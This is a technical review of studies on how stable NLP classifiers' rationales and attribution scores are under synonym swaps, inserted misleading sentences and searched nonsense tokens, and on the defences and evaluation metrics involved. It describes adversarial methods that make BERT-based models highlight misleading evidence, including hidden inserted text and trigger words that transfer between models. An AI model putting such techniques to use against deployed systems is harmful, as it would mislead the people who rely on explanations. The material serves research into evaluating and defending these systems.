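If each of the four content words in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" has three acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 4⁴ = 256 versions, including the original. A program can easily try them all, but it can't try every version of a long review. Most searches are therefore greedy, going through the words one at a time and keeping whichever replacement lowers the agreement most. That takes 12 trials for the example sentence. But a greedy search can miss two replacements that lower the agreement only when made together, so failing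 to find a harmful change doesn't prove that a rationale is stable.

*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* compared a greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten changed texts at a time and recombines the best of them. On symptom descriptions, the greedy search changed LIME's top-ranked word in 22 percent of texts and the genetic algorithm in 50 percent. On tweets, the rates were similar, at 45 and 47 percent. The paper reports using only 20 texts per dataset, but 22 percent of 20 isn't a whole number, so the two searches may not have covered exactly the same texts.

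### Synonym swaps that reorder attribution scores

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, ran a greedy search against eight ways of scoring tokens. In each of 200 texts per dataset, the search could replace up to four words with synonyms, as long as BERT's probability for its original answer moved by at most 0.1, a much stricter limit than requiring the same label. The stability score is Spearman's correlation between the rankings of all tokens before and after the change. The table shows most of the stability scores for BERT on SST-2, along with comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

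| Scoring method | Stability under search | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small steps | 0.853 | 0.373 |
| Plain gradients | 0.850 | 0.371 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.420 |
| Repeated small steps, times input | 0.605 | 0.390 |
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.498 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | 0.202 |

LIME has the highest comprehensiveness but one of the lowest stability scores, while plain gradients have high stability and fairly low comprehensiveness. The two scores can differ because comprehensiveness depends on whether the top words matter in one particular text, while stability depends on whether the ranking stays similar when that text is changed. Someone who chose a method by comprehensiveness alone would pick LIME without learning how much its rankings can change.

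Yin and colleagues introduced the two "small steps" methods, which use a technique from research on adversarial attacks. The methods take 50 small steps within a small region around the original embeddings, each of which lowers the model's confidence, instead of relying on the gradient at a single point. A token's score is the distance its embedding has moved or, in the second version, that movement multiplied by the embedding.

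With a single step, these methods reduce to the ordinary gradient methods. For the distance version, the other 49 steps raise stability by only 0.003 on SST-2, 0.034 on Yelp reviews and 0.026 on news articles. The gain over gradient times input is much larger, from 0.336 to 0.605 on SST-2. The paper's example, "A very funny movie", suggests why. Gradient times input gives every word a score that rounds to zero, so tiny differences decide the ranking. The version with repeated steps puts "funny" clearly first.

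Stability also depends on the classifier. When Yin and colleagues used a recurrent network instead of BERT, gradient times input scored 0.692 on SST-2, even though they allowed that network's output to change by twice as much as BERT's.

Some of the changed texts are poor. The search turned "This is a film well worth seeing" into "This is a films well worth staring". In news articles it turned "billion" into "trillion" and "general motors" into "comprehensive motors". Two of the printed examples for BERT also exceed the cap on the change in output, at 0.12 and 0.15. The scores are therefore probably lower than a search restricted to valid changes would give. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the scores, because every method was tested with the same synonym lists and limits.

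Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, measured how much the search contributes by comparing it with random picks from the same candidate replacements. They used integrated gradients, which always give the same scores for the same text. For DistilBERT on SST-2, with fewer than 10 percent of the words changed, the rank correlation was 0.80 for random picks and 0.65 for the search. Random replacement alone therefore accounted for more than half of the lost correlation. With 40 to 50 percent of the words changed, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.31.

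This search had to preserve only the label. After four replacements, DistilBERT's average confidence had dropped from 0.97 to 0.82, so some of the rankings may have changed because the model's decision had become less clear.

### LIME's own randomness

Yin and colleagues report a stability of −0.343 for random scores, although two random rankings should have an average correlation of about 0. The figure is lower because the search gets a new random ranking for every changed text it tries and keeps the one that differs most from the original. A search therefore exaggerates the instability of any method that involves randomness, because it selects for chance differences between runs as well as differences caused by the changed words.

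LIME is especially prone to this problem because it estimates its scores from random deletions. Burger and colleagues argued in 2023 that Sinha and colleagues' LIME results were too pessimistic because they used only 500 altered copies of each text, while LIME's default is 5,000. With so few copies, LIME's rankings vary a lot even when the text stays the same. The search could also replace the top-ranked words, which naturally changes the ranking. For LIME on SST-2, Sinha and colleagues' tables for rank correlation and for overlap among the top words contain identical numbers, so at least one set must be wrong.

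The same objections probably apply to the study by Yin and colleagues, which used at most 800 copies and started each search with the top-ranked word. On Yelp reviews, which average 120 words, LIME's stability was 0.002, which is what two unrelated rankings would score. Noise is a more likely cause of this low score than four synonyms.

Burger and colleagues designed a search that avoids both problems. It used between 1,500 and 4,500 copies, depending on the length of the texts, and left the most important words alone. It could change up to 10 percent of the words, or three words in short texts. They compared it with random rewording and with LIME's variation on unchanged text. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top for BERT:

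| Texts | Top words compared | Unchanged text | Random rewording | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Tweets | 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

On film reviews, 17 percent of the top words dropped out even when nothing had changed. Random rewording raised this to 20 percent, and searching for the worst change raised it to 28 percent.

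Even the last 8 points may be partly noise. Suppose LIME usually keeps four of its top five words when rerun on the same text, but only three in one run out of ten. A search that tries 20 changed texts then has an 88 percent chance of including at least one such run, even if none of the changes has any effect. A fair baseline would be the lowest agreement across the same number of runs on the unchanged text.

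Single examples can still show large changes. In one description of symptoms, the search replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. Showing that the two replacements caused the drop would require running LIME several times on both versions.

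### Sentences written to mislead

Select-then-predict models seem well placed to resist irrelevant text, because the selector can leave it out before the predictor sees it. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to each text. They used rules to write sentences that ought to mislead any model, rather than searching for the worst sentence for each model. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", for example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the evidence.

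They compared an ordinary BERT classifier that reads the full text with two select-then-predict models, the information bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues and SPECTRA. The table shows how many points each model lost in accuracy, or in F1 for SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a passage:

| Dataset | Full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
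| FEVER | 12.8 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| MultiRC | 7.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| SQuAD | 28.1 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| Beer reviews | 34.3 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 20.2 | 34.7 | 43.2 |

Chen and colleagues summarize the losses as under 10 percent in many cases for select-then-predict models, against 11 to 27 percent for full-text models. Their detailed results are more mixed, with full-text losses ranging from 7.7 to 34.3 points. Selection helped greatly on beer reviews but hurt on hotel reviews, where SPECTRA ended up at 51.3 percent, about the same as guessing. The very small losses on MultiRC are less impressive than they look, because SPECTRA started at only 63.8 percent and always giving the more common answer scores 54.8 percent.

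The hotel result occurred because the selector picked the wrong word. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the information bottleneck model selected the adjective 98.5 percent of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", the model selected it half the time. On beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. The hotel model had learned to select words about cleanliness, the aspect it was rating, regardless of what they described.

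The usual measures barely reflect this failure. Across all the misleading sentences for hotel reviews, the model selected an average of 18.4 percent of the added tokens, and its overlap with human marks fell only from 23.5 to 22.6. But "My car is dirty." has five tokens if the full stop counts as one, so a model that selects only "dirty" has a capture rate of 20 percent. The capture rate can therefore be low even when the model selects the one added word that reverses the prediction.

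On FEVER, where rationales consist of whole sentences, the information bottleneck model selected the added sentence in 56 percent of texts when that sentence came first. Its accuracy was 91.1 percent when it selected the human-marked evidence without the added sentence, 83.3 percent when it selected both, and 73.6 percent when it selected only the added sentence.

On SQuAD, the same model's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the misleading sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned where useful sentences usually appear in the training data.

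Training the selector on human rationales did not protect it from added sentences. On FEVER, this training raised the share of texts in which the information bottleneck model selected the added sentence from 56 to 88 percent. On MultiRC, the model's overlap with human marks rose from 15.8 to 36.1, but the share of added sentences it selected also rose, from 35.8 to 58.7 percent. This is probably because the selector learned to select sentences that resemble evidence, and the added sentences share many words with the question or claim.

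The accuracy of the model supervised with human rationales also fell further, by 8.8 points compared with 5.2 on FEVER and by 5.0 compared with 1.8 on MultiRC, mostly because it started higher. With the misleading sentence, the two versions scored 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, and 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC. Supervision with human rationales made the selections worse under attack but left accuracy about the same.

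### Inserted words that leave the prediction alone

The misleading sentences were meant to change predictions. Zhang and colleagues instead searched for words that change the rationale and leave the prediction as it was. Their search looks for the inserted words that maximize

average of (difference between the masks − β × difference between the predictions)

where β, which they set to 0.9, controls how heavily the search penalizes a changed prediction. One version of the search pushes the selector away from the tokens it chose before. The other tries to make it select only the inserted words.

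The search finds one set of words to insert into every text in a dataset. The main experiments used 25 words, in five groups of five. The search needs full access to the model, including its gradients. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 tests, covering every combination of five select-then-predict models, five datasets, two types of encoder (the network that reads the text), training with and without human rationales, and two versions of the search. They considered predictions generally consistent if accuracy changed by no more than 5 points.

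Their clearest figures are for SPECTRA on beer reviews, where they also tried Chen and colleagues' kind of sentence. All figures are percentages:

| | Searched words | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 91.7 → 91.1 | 91.1 → 76.9 |
| Overlap with human marks before and after | 38.6 → 26.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |
| Inserted tokens that entered the rationale | 51.1 | 14.9 |
| Old rationale that remained | 58.5 | 83.3 |
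| Human-marked part of the old rationale that remained | 83.1 | 90.7 |

Adding the misleading sentence lowered accuracy by 14 points but hardly changed the overlap between the model's rationales and the human-marked text. The words found by search greatly reduced that overlap but had little effect on accuracy. A model can therefore look robust in one test and fragile in the other, so a study of rationales can't rely on tests designed for predictions.

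About 13 of the 25 inserted tokens entered the rationale. SPECTRA caps the rationale at a share of the text. With a cap of 20 percent, for example, 25 extra tokens would allow only five extra selections, so the other eight or so would have to displace original words if the rationale was already at the cap. SPECTRA lost 42 percent of its old rationale but only 17 percent of the part that people had also marked as evidence, so it mainly dropped words that people hadn't marked.

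In other models, the selection moved to punctuation, function words or content about the wrong aspect. In the original model of Lei and colleagues, it moved to punctuation in 57 percent of the affected beer reviews. Zhang and colleagues see this as degeneration, the tendency of a selector and predictor to settle on meaningless tokens. In their view, the inserted words bring out this tendency in a model that has already been trained.

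They also tested three things that might have helped: a stronger encoder, training on human rationales, and training on altered texts. Models built on BERT generally lost more overlap with human marks than models built on a smaller recurrent network, but they had started higher and lost a smaller share of their starting value, so it is unclear whether BERT made the rationales more fragile. Training on human rationales didn't prevent the shift either, and those models selected more of the inserted and meaningless tokens. Training the original model on altered texts to make its predictions robust did not significantly improve its rationales, and on film reviews the recurrent version became more vulnerable.

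Words found for one model also worked on others, with slightly weaker effects, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need access to the target model. Groups of words near the end of a text had more effect than groups near the beginning. Zhang and colleagues write that this agrees with Chen and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues found the beginning more damaging. The two studies tested this on different datasets, and selectors may be most vulnerable where evidence usually appears in their training data.

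### Whether inserted nonsense is a fair test

The texts in these experiments don't read like real reviews, so they fail the check that a changed text should read naturally. One hotel review opens with "subsequently either well on one" before it praises the location, and a beer review contains "assassinated hitler". A selector trained only on real reviews has had no training on such strings, so its failure on them is weak evidence of what it does when someone rephrases a sentence.

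Inserting nonsense has an advantage over swapping synonyms because it leaves every original word in place. The old rationale is still available and correct, and the original and changed texts can be aligned exactly. A synonym swap can damage the evidence. In one symptom description, the greedy search in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* replaced "knees" with "hips". A method may be right to react to that change, but it is clearly wrong if it selects the nonsense phrase "subsequently either well" as the reason for a positive hotel review.

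Zhang and colleagues argue that such attacks would make people distrust the model. That seems doubtful when people can see the whole text, because they would probably blame the strange words for the strange rationale. The threat is more serious if they see only the highlighted words, or if the inserted text is hidden, for example as white text on a white web page.

The amount of inserted text matters too. The beer reviews average 143 tokens, so 25 more make up about 15 percent of the new text. To separate the effect of the search from the effect of adding more text, the result should be compared with that of inserting 25 random words in the same positions, rather than a single short sentence. Chen and colleagues found that a random string of words or a random Wikipedia sentence lowered their models' accuracy by only about 1 to 2 points. This suggests that random insertions do little harm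 to predictions, but rationales may be more sensitive.

Inserting nonsense into a text is a fair way to test whether a selector can ignore irrelevant tokens, but it is a poor way to estimate stability under rewording. A study that uses both insertion and rewording should report the results separately.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to train the selector to leave out added text. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalized the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, the share of texts in which the information bottleneck model selected the misleading sentence fell from 56 to 9 percent, and its accuracy loss fell from 5.2 to 0.6 points. For the version trained on human rationales, the share fell from 88 to 30 percent and the accuracy loss from 8.8 to 3.9 points.

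This is encouraging because the training sentences had nothing to do with the texts, while the test sentences were written to look relevant. But the information bottleneck model also selected neither the human-marked evidence nor the misleading sentence in 25 percent of texts, up from 12 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar defence from 2023, which trains the selector to mask out adversarial text so that the predictor can still give the right answer. Neither defence trains the selector to handle reworded evidence.

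Other defences aim to protect predictions. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on copies of texts in which they had changed names, places and numbers outside the human-marked rationale, and added small disturbances to the embeddings during training. When they attacked predictions on 100 film reviews, one attack succeeded 96.7 percent of the time against an ordinary BERT classifier and 26.9 percent of the time against their model.

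These success rates overstate the improvement. They cover only reviews that a model classified correctly before the attack, and the published figures are consistent only if the defended model had classified 52 of the 100 correctly, despite its reported accuracy of 94 percent. A safer comparison is the number of reviews still classified correctly after the attack, which was 3 for the ordinary classifier and 38 for the defended model.

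Li, Hu and colleagues chose not to test whether the rationales themselves stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues later used the altered texts from this work in their own test of adversarial training, which did not significantly improve rationales. But they trained the original select-then-predict model on those texts, so the full method with disturbed embeddings might do better.

Sinha and colleagues included a BERT model trained to resist attacks on its predictions. With fewer than 10 percent of the words changed on SST-2, its rank correlation was 0.53 under the search and 0.73 for random picks, both lower than DistilBERT's. A model with robust predictions can therefore still have explanations that are easy to disturb. The results don't show that the training made the explanations worse, because the paper reports none for an ordinary BERT model.

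A2I, a 2025 training method by Liu, Niu and colleagues, uses an attacker that leaves the text unchanged, so the results don't show whether rationales would stay the same if the text were edited.

Research on attacks has spread to other kinds of data. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) changes the explanations of models that combine images and text, using alterations that people can't see and only partial knowledge of the model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) instead changes the prediction to a chosen label while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. Anyone who assumes that an unchanged explanation means an unchanged decision would miss this attack.

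## What a low or a high stability score shows

Suppose 200 film reviews and their rewordings pass every validity check, and the rationales for the two versions have an average agreement of 0.72. This score alone doesn't show that rewording changed the rationales, because LIME can return different words for the same text, and so can a selector that draws its mask at random. The first step is to run the method twice on the unchanged reviews.

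### The repeat-run baseline

If rationales for the original and reworded texts agree at 0.72, and two runs on the unchanged text agree at 0.80, rewording accounts for 0.08 of the 0.28 shortfall from perfect agreement. The method's own randomness accounts for the other 0.20. Subtracting the scores is fair because each compares two separate runs and so includes the same kind of noise. The result is still approximate, since the method may be noisier on the reworded texts. Running it twice on those texts would show whether it is. If those runs agree at 0.76, the average baseline is 0.78 and the gap due to rewording shrinks to 0.06.

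The gap between the two agreement scores also has a margin of error. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 across reviews, 200 reviews give a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 to 0.12. With 30 reviews, the interval would be about −0.03 to 0.19, so rewording might have had no effect.

Fixing the program's random seed can hide the noise. Two runs of LIME on the same text then delete the same words and agree perfectly, which suggests a baseline of 1. But if a rewording adds a word, the same seed produces a different pattern of deletions, so the comparison between the original and reworded texts still contains noise. It is better to average LIME's scores over several runs with different seeds before choosing the top words. This raises the baseline and makes a real gap easier to detect.

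### Retraining with other seeds

A rewording comparison uses the same trained model both times, so differences between training runs can't cause the gap. But they do affect how well the result applies to other training runs. Suppose five runs give gaps of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15. The average is 0.08, but someone who trained only the last model would report almost twice that. Another method with a gap of 0.05 from a single run wouldn't clearly be better.

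Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured how much explanations of the same text differ between training runs. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, to separate news from opinion articles, repeating the training 200 times on the same 8,000 articles and changing only the random seed. The seed set the starting weights of the final layers, the order of the training texts, and the neurons switched off at each step.

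They then kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracy ranged from 95.4 to 96.6 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They scored the words with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. This method has no randomness, so any disagreement had to come from training.

For two short news passages that all the models labeled correctly, the correlation between the scores from different models averaged only 0.15 for one passage and 0.42 for the other. In one example, two models put most of the weight on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while another emphasized "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A reader would take these as quite different reasons, and the models' accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic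 features gave the same explanation after every training run, but its accuracy was only 88.9 percent.

Two passages are a small sample, and correlations between scores don't show how much the top words overlap. A follow-up, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025), comes closer to extractive rationales by keeping only the seven highest-scoring words of a 51-word text for each of 100 models. Together, the models selected most of the words in the text when training adjusted the whole network, but only ten different words when it adjusted just the final layers. Any two sets of seven words out of ten share at least four, so the Jaccard index between two of those rationales can't fall below 0.4.

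The follow-up also replaced comparisons between pairs of models with the correlation between each model's scores and the average of the other models' scores. This is quicker to compute but gives higher numbers. If two models' scores typically correlate at r, one model's scores correlate with the average of many others at about √r, so the earlier values of 0.15 and 0.42 would become roughly 0.39 and 0.65.

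*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) uses the same measure to test when training randomness affects explanations most. The researchers built ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. Across 100 models, the explanations were almost perfectly stable, and shuffling the words reduced stability only slightly. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the only sign of the second class was the absence of "John". Stability for that class fell to about 0.7, although the models could still learn the task perfectly.

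This result applies to extractive rationales in general, because they can only include words that are in the text. If a spam filter accepts an email because it contains nothing suspicious, there may be no right words to select, so a low stability score for such emails isn't evidence of a bad method. Reporting stability separately for each class would expose the problem.

Loncour and colleagues found larger differences between two real tasks: sorting abstracts into astrophysics and number theory, and sorting French articles into news and opinion. They suggest the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, but the texts also differed in length and language. Whatever the cause, a seed comparison on one task is a poor predictor of the result on another.

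### Whether the model or the method caused the change

Even after the baseline and several training runs confirm a gap, either the classifier or the explanation method could be the cause. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to separate the two in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. Noise in the input affects the classifier first and then the explanation method, so they compared it with noise added directly to the classifier's output probabilities, which bypasses the classifier.

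Tang and colleagues tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on four datasets, with BERT and two older kinds of network. They added input noise to the word embeddings, and set the noise levels so that input and output noise lowered accuracy about equally. As the input noise increased, the word rankings and the top five words changed more and more. Output noise changed neither, even at the highest level. They conclude that the classifier is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

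A simpler explanation for the complete lack of change under output noise may be that every altered copy of a text received the same noise. LIME compares the probabilities for many such copies, and the paper's formula indexes the noise by class but not by copy. If the noise is the same for every copy, the ranking can't change as long as the noisy probabilities still have a positive total. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for the full example sentence, 0.60 without "superb" and 0.80 without "acting". Adding 0.25 to each of these probabilities and rescaling so that the two classes again add up to 1 gives 0.92, 0.68 and 0.84. The drops shrink from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.24 and 0.08, but "superb" still matters three times as much as "acting".

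Adding separate noise to each copy would properly test the explanation methods. Even the lowest nonzero noise level had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is very large for a probability. With 200 copies of a 20-word text, separate noise at that level would move each word's weight by roughly 0.07, enough to reorder many of the words. The rankings did not change, which suggests that all the copies received the same noise. If so, the experiment reveals little about the explanation methods.

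Tang and colleagues also simulated LIME's calculation and computed its condition number, which limits how much the calculation can magnify errors in the probabilities. The condition number was below 7 in all 500 simulations with 20-word texts, well under 30, the limit they cite for stable systems. This is better evidence, but it doesn't account for LIME drawing its copies at random. In 2023, Burger and colleagues kept the text and the classifier fixed and varied the number of copies, and LIME's explanations changed noticeably. LIME therefore causes some of the change after a rewording, though the classifier may well cause most of it.

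A more direct check is to compare how well the old and new rationales support the prediction on the new text. Suppose that replacing "plot" with "storyline" in the example sentence moves the rationale from "acting is superb" to "thin but the". If the classifier gives the predicted label a probability of 0.85 from "acting is superb" alone and only 0.45 from "thin but the", the old rationale still supports the prediction and the method has picked worse words. In "Superb acting and a superb script", a rationale might move from "Superb acting" to "a superb script". If each phrase alone scores 0.93, the method has switched between two adequate reasons. This check distinguishes harmless changes from bad ones, but it can't prove which words the classifier used.

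### High scores that explain nothing

A selector that always marks the first three words is perfectly stable under one-for-one synonym swaps. But it would mark those words even for a classifier that ignores them, so its output can't explain the classifier's decisions. Stability therefore has to be measured alongside other checks that such a selector would fail.

The table compares it with two other selectors, using invented probabilities for the same classifier. The random selector draws three new words every time.

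| Selector | Jaccard index after a synonym swap | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Selects "wooden" when it replaces "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three words | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | Never |
| Three random words | 0.23 on average | 0.15 | 0.30 | One time in three |
| "acting is superb" | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | Yes |

Every column except stability distinguishes the first selector from the last. The random selector provides the reference values. A comprehensiveness of 0.15 is not evidence that a rationale matters, because the same number of random words scores equally well. The random selector has to choose as many words as each rationale contains, because removing more words usually removes more evidence. It also has to draw new positions each time, or it becomes another constant selector with perfect stability.

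In the last column, "wooden" replaces "superb", which reverses the correct label and makes "acting is wooden" the best rationale. Its mask is identical to the mask for "acting is superb" because both phrases occupy positions 7 to 9. A check that only tests whether the mask has changed would therefore fail both the good selector and the constant one, and would usually pass the random one. A better check is whether the new rationale includes the word that reversed the label.

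A method can pass that check and still give wrong rationales. A program that looks up words in a list of praise and criticism would select "superb" and then "wooden", and would be stable under most synonym swaps. If the classifier relies on "but", these rationales are wrong. Measuring comprehensiveness would reveal the error, because removing "superb" would hardly change the probability.

### Choosing among the companion checks

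Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different rationales. Take "The film is not bad", which a classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.80, and compare two one-word rationales:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability of it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "film" | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In "The film is not bad", the word "not" scores better than "film" on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "The film is bad". "Film" scores better on sufficiency, because "not" looks negative on its own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can disagree in this way. Infidelity, which applies to attribution scores, is the average squared error when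 the scores are used to predict how the output will change when the input changes.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so researchers have to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study is the notice in which US lenders must tell people the main reasons they were refused credit. In text classification, someone who wants to know what to change in a blocked message needs a comprehensive rationale, while a moderator who sees only the highlighted words needs a sufficient one.

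How a check removes words can also decide which method wins. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared three attribution methods on SST-2. Leave-one-out is another name for occlusion, Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives, and HEDGE scores a span by padding out everything else. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
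|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a random ranking would do badly on all three tests. But the result is a good reason not to judge which method is best from a single test, especially when the margins are as small as 0.013.

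Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that sufficiency scores from deleting the words outside a rationale largely agreed with those from masking them, although earlier work had led them to expect a contrast. Across six datasets, the average scores correlated at 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia, a small language model that predicts text from left to right. The scores had the same sign in 13 of 14 versions of the tasks for BERT and in 12 for Pythia. These results compare averages over whole datasets, so the two methods might still give conflicting scores for individual texts.

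In the same study, Kamp and colleagues examined what sufficiency measures when people have marked the rationales. The texts with the highest scores were generally the ones that models classified correctly, although the researchers had expected a low score to identify rationales that help a model classify correctly. They propose renaming the measure "contextual impact", because it depends on how the rest of the text interacts with the rationale.

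Part of that pattern follows from how the score is calculated. They subtracted the probability of the correct label given the rationale from its probability given the full text. With two classes, the difference can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, so the model's prediction from the full text must be right. A difference below −0.5 is possible only if that prediction is wrong. They observed this same threshold in one of their tasks. Their warning against reading a sufficiency score in isolation still holds, because average scores for the same human rationales differed considerably between models. This variation is another reason to report a random selector's score alongside the sufficiency score.

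### Edits that change the prediction

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, reverse the usual stability test by searching for small edits that change the classifier's answer and then measuring how much the explanation changes. In their view, a faithful explanation must change too, because the classifier's reasoning must have changed. They call this a necessary test, so failing it counts against a method, but passing doesn't prove the method faithful.

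Their edits replaced words with similar ones, altered characters, or swapped details such as names and places. They kept only edits after which the classifier was at least 70 percent confident in its new answer, which excludes cases where the probability merely slipped from 0.51 to 0.49. If τ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle lists with different words, the distance between the two explanations is (1 − τ)/2. Identical rankings score 0, unrelated rankings 0.5 and reversed rankings 1. These are the results for BERT after word replacements, with comprehensiveness on SST-2 for comparison:

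| Method | Comprehensiveness | Distance, SST-2 | Distance, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients, times input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradients | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The new test and comprehensiveness give different results for gradient times input. Yin and colleagues likewise found that stability and comprehensiveness rank methods differently. Manna and Sett consider plain gradients the least sensitive method. But a method that returned random scores would average 0.5, well above plain gradients, so a large distance alone isn't evidence of faithfulness.

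Scores above 0.5 may also have a cause unrelated to reasoning. With two classes, a word that adds 0.3 to "positive" takes 0.3 away from "negative". When the predicted label flips, a signed explanation of the new label reverses its ranking even if every word has the same effect as before. Plain gradient scores usually have no sign, so their rankings don't reverse in this way. AG News has four classes, which makes an exact reversal less likely, and the distances for all five other methods were smaller there. Explaining the same class before and after the edit would remove this effect.

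### Whether a faithful rationale has to be stable

The argument for requiring stability depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust explanations should help researchers find causally faithful ones, because findings that hold across several explanations probably reflect the model's behaviour.

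The assumption combines two claims that aren't equally strong. The first, that different decisions require different reasoning, is hard to deny, since the same reasoning applied to much the same evidence should give the same answer. Manna and Sett's test relies on this claim. Stability tests rely on the second claim, that similar decisions require similar reasoning, which is the one critics reject.

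Ju and colleagues point out that a two-label classifier would give two inputs the same label half the time even if its reasoning were completely random. To show that reasoning can change while the label stays the same, they trained a select-then-predict model with the stretched variables of Bastings and colleagues. The model selected 20 percent of the words in SST-2 sentences and reached 85.6 percent accuracy. They then searched for synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted label, and counted synonyms as the same word when comparing selections.

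With up to 10 percent of the words replaced, the average F1 between the original and new rationales was 0.32. In 31.8 percent of sentences, the search found a version whose rationale had no words in common with the original. With up to 20 percent replaced, the figures were 0.18 and 50.5 percent. The predictor receives only the selected words, so it reached the same answer from different evidence. A faithful rationale has to change in those cases, and a stability test would wrongly give it a lower score for doing so.

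One reply is that the selector reads the whole sentence, so it might reach a decision for the same reason both times but pass on different words, as Zheng and colleagues showed is possible. The predictor's evidence would then change even though the model's reason had not. The experiment also used a worst-case search on a kind of model that varies greatly between training runs, so it shows that such changes are possible but doesn't show that they are common under ordinary rewording. It still refutes the claim that every faithful rationale must be stable.

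*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) supports the critics by proving that if tiny changes to an input can make a model's output jump, any explanation that tracks the output must be unstable. This result applies less to pairs of inputs where the probability hardly moves. *Rethinking Robustness* argues that even a strict limit on visible changes isn't enough, because inputs that look alike to people may not be alike to the model. For images, it therefore uses a generative model to create pairs that the classifier treats as similar. Ju and colleagues suggest the simpler precautions of testing explanation methods on classifiers trained to resist adversarial edits and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

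The same dispute arises over training seeds. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a second assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, the differences Bogaert and colleagues found would count against their explanation method. But their 100 models agreed only on the texts selected for the comparison, and two networks can learn different cues for the same label.

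Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples to show that methods aren't perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A stability score fits that approach if it is one piece of evidence among several. A low score counts against the method when the model's probabilities barely change and the old rationale still works on the new text. Without such evidence, the model may have changed its reasons, and a user who wants consistent explanations may need a different model.

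### What a stability report should state

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls a selection stable if adding a few more features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. If "acting is superb" gives a positive prediction and adding any one of the other six words except "thin" preserves it, the stability rate for one added word is 5/6. Calculating this rate doesn't require rewording the text or extracting a second rationale.

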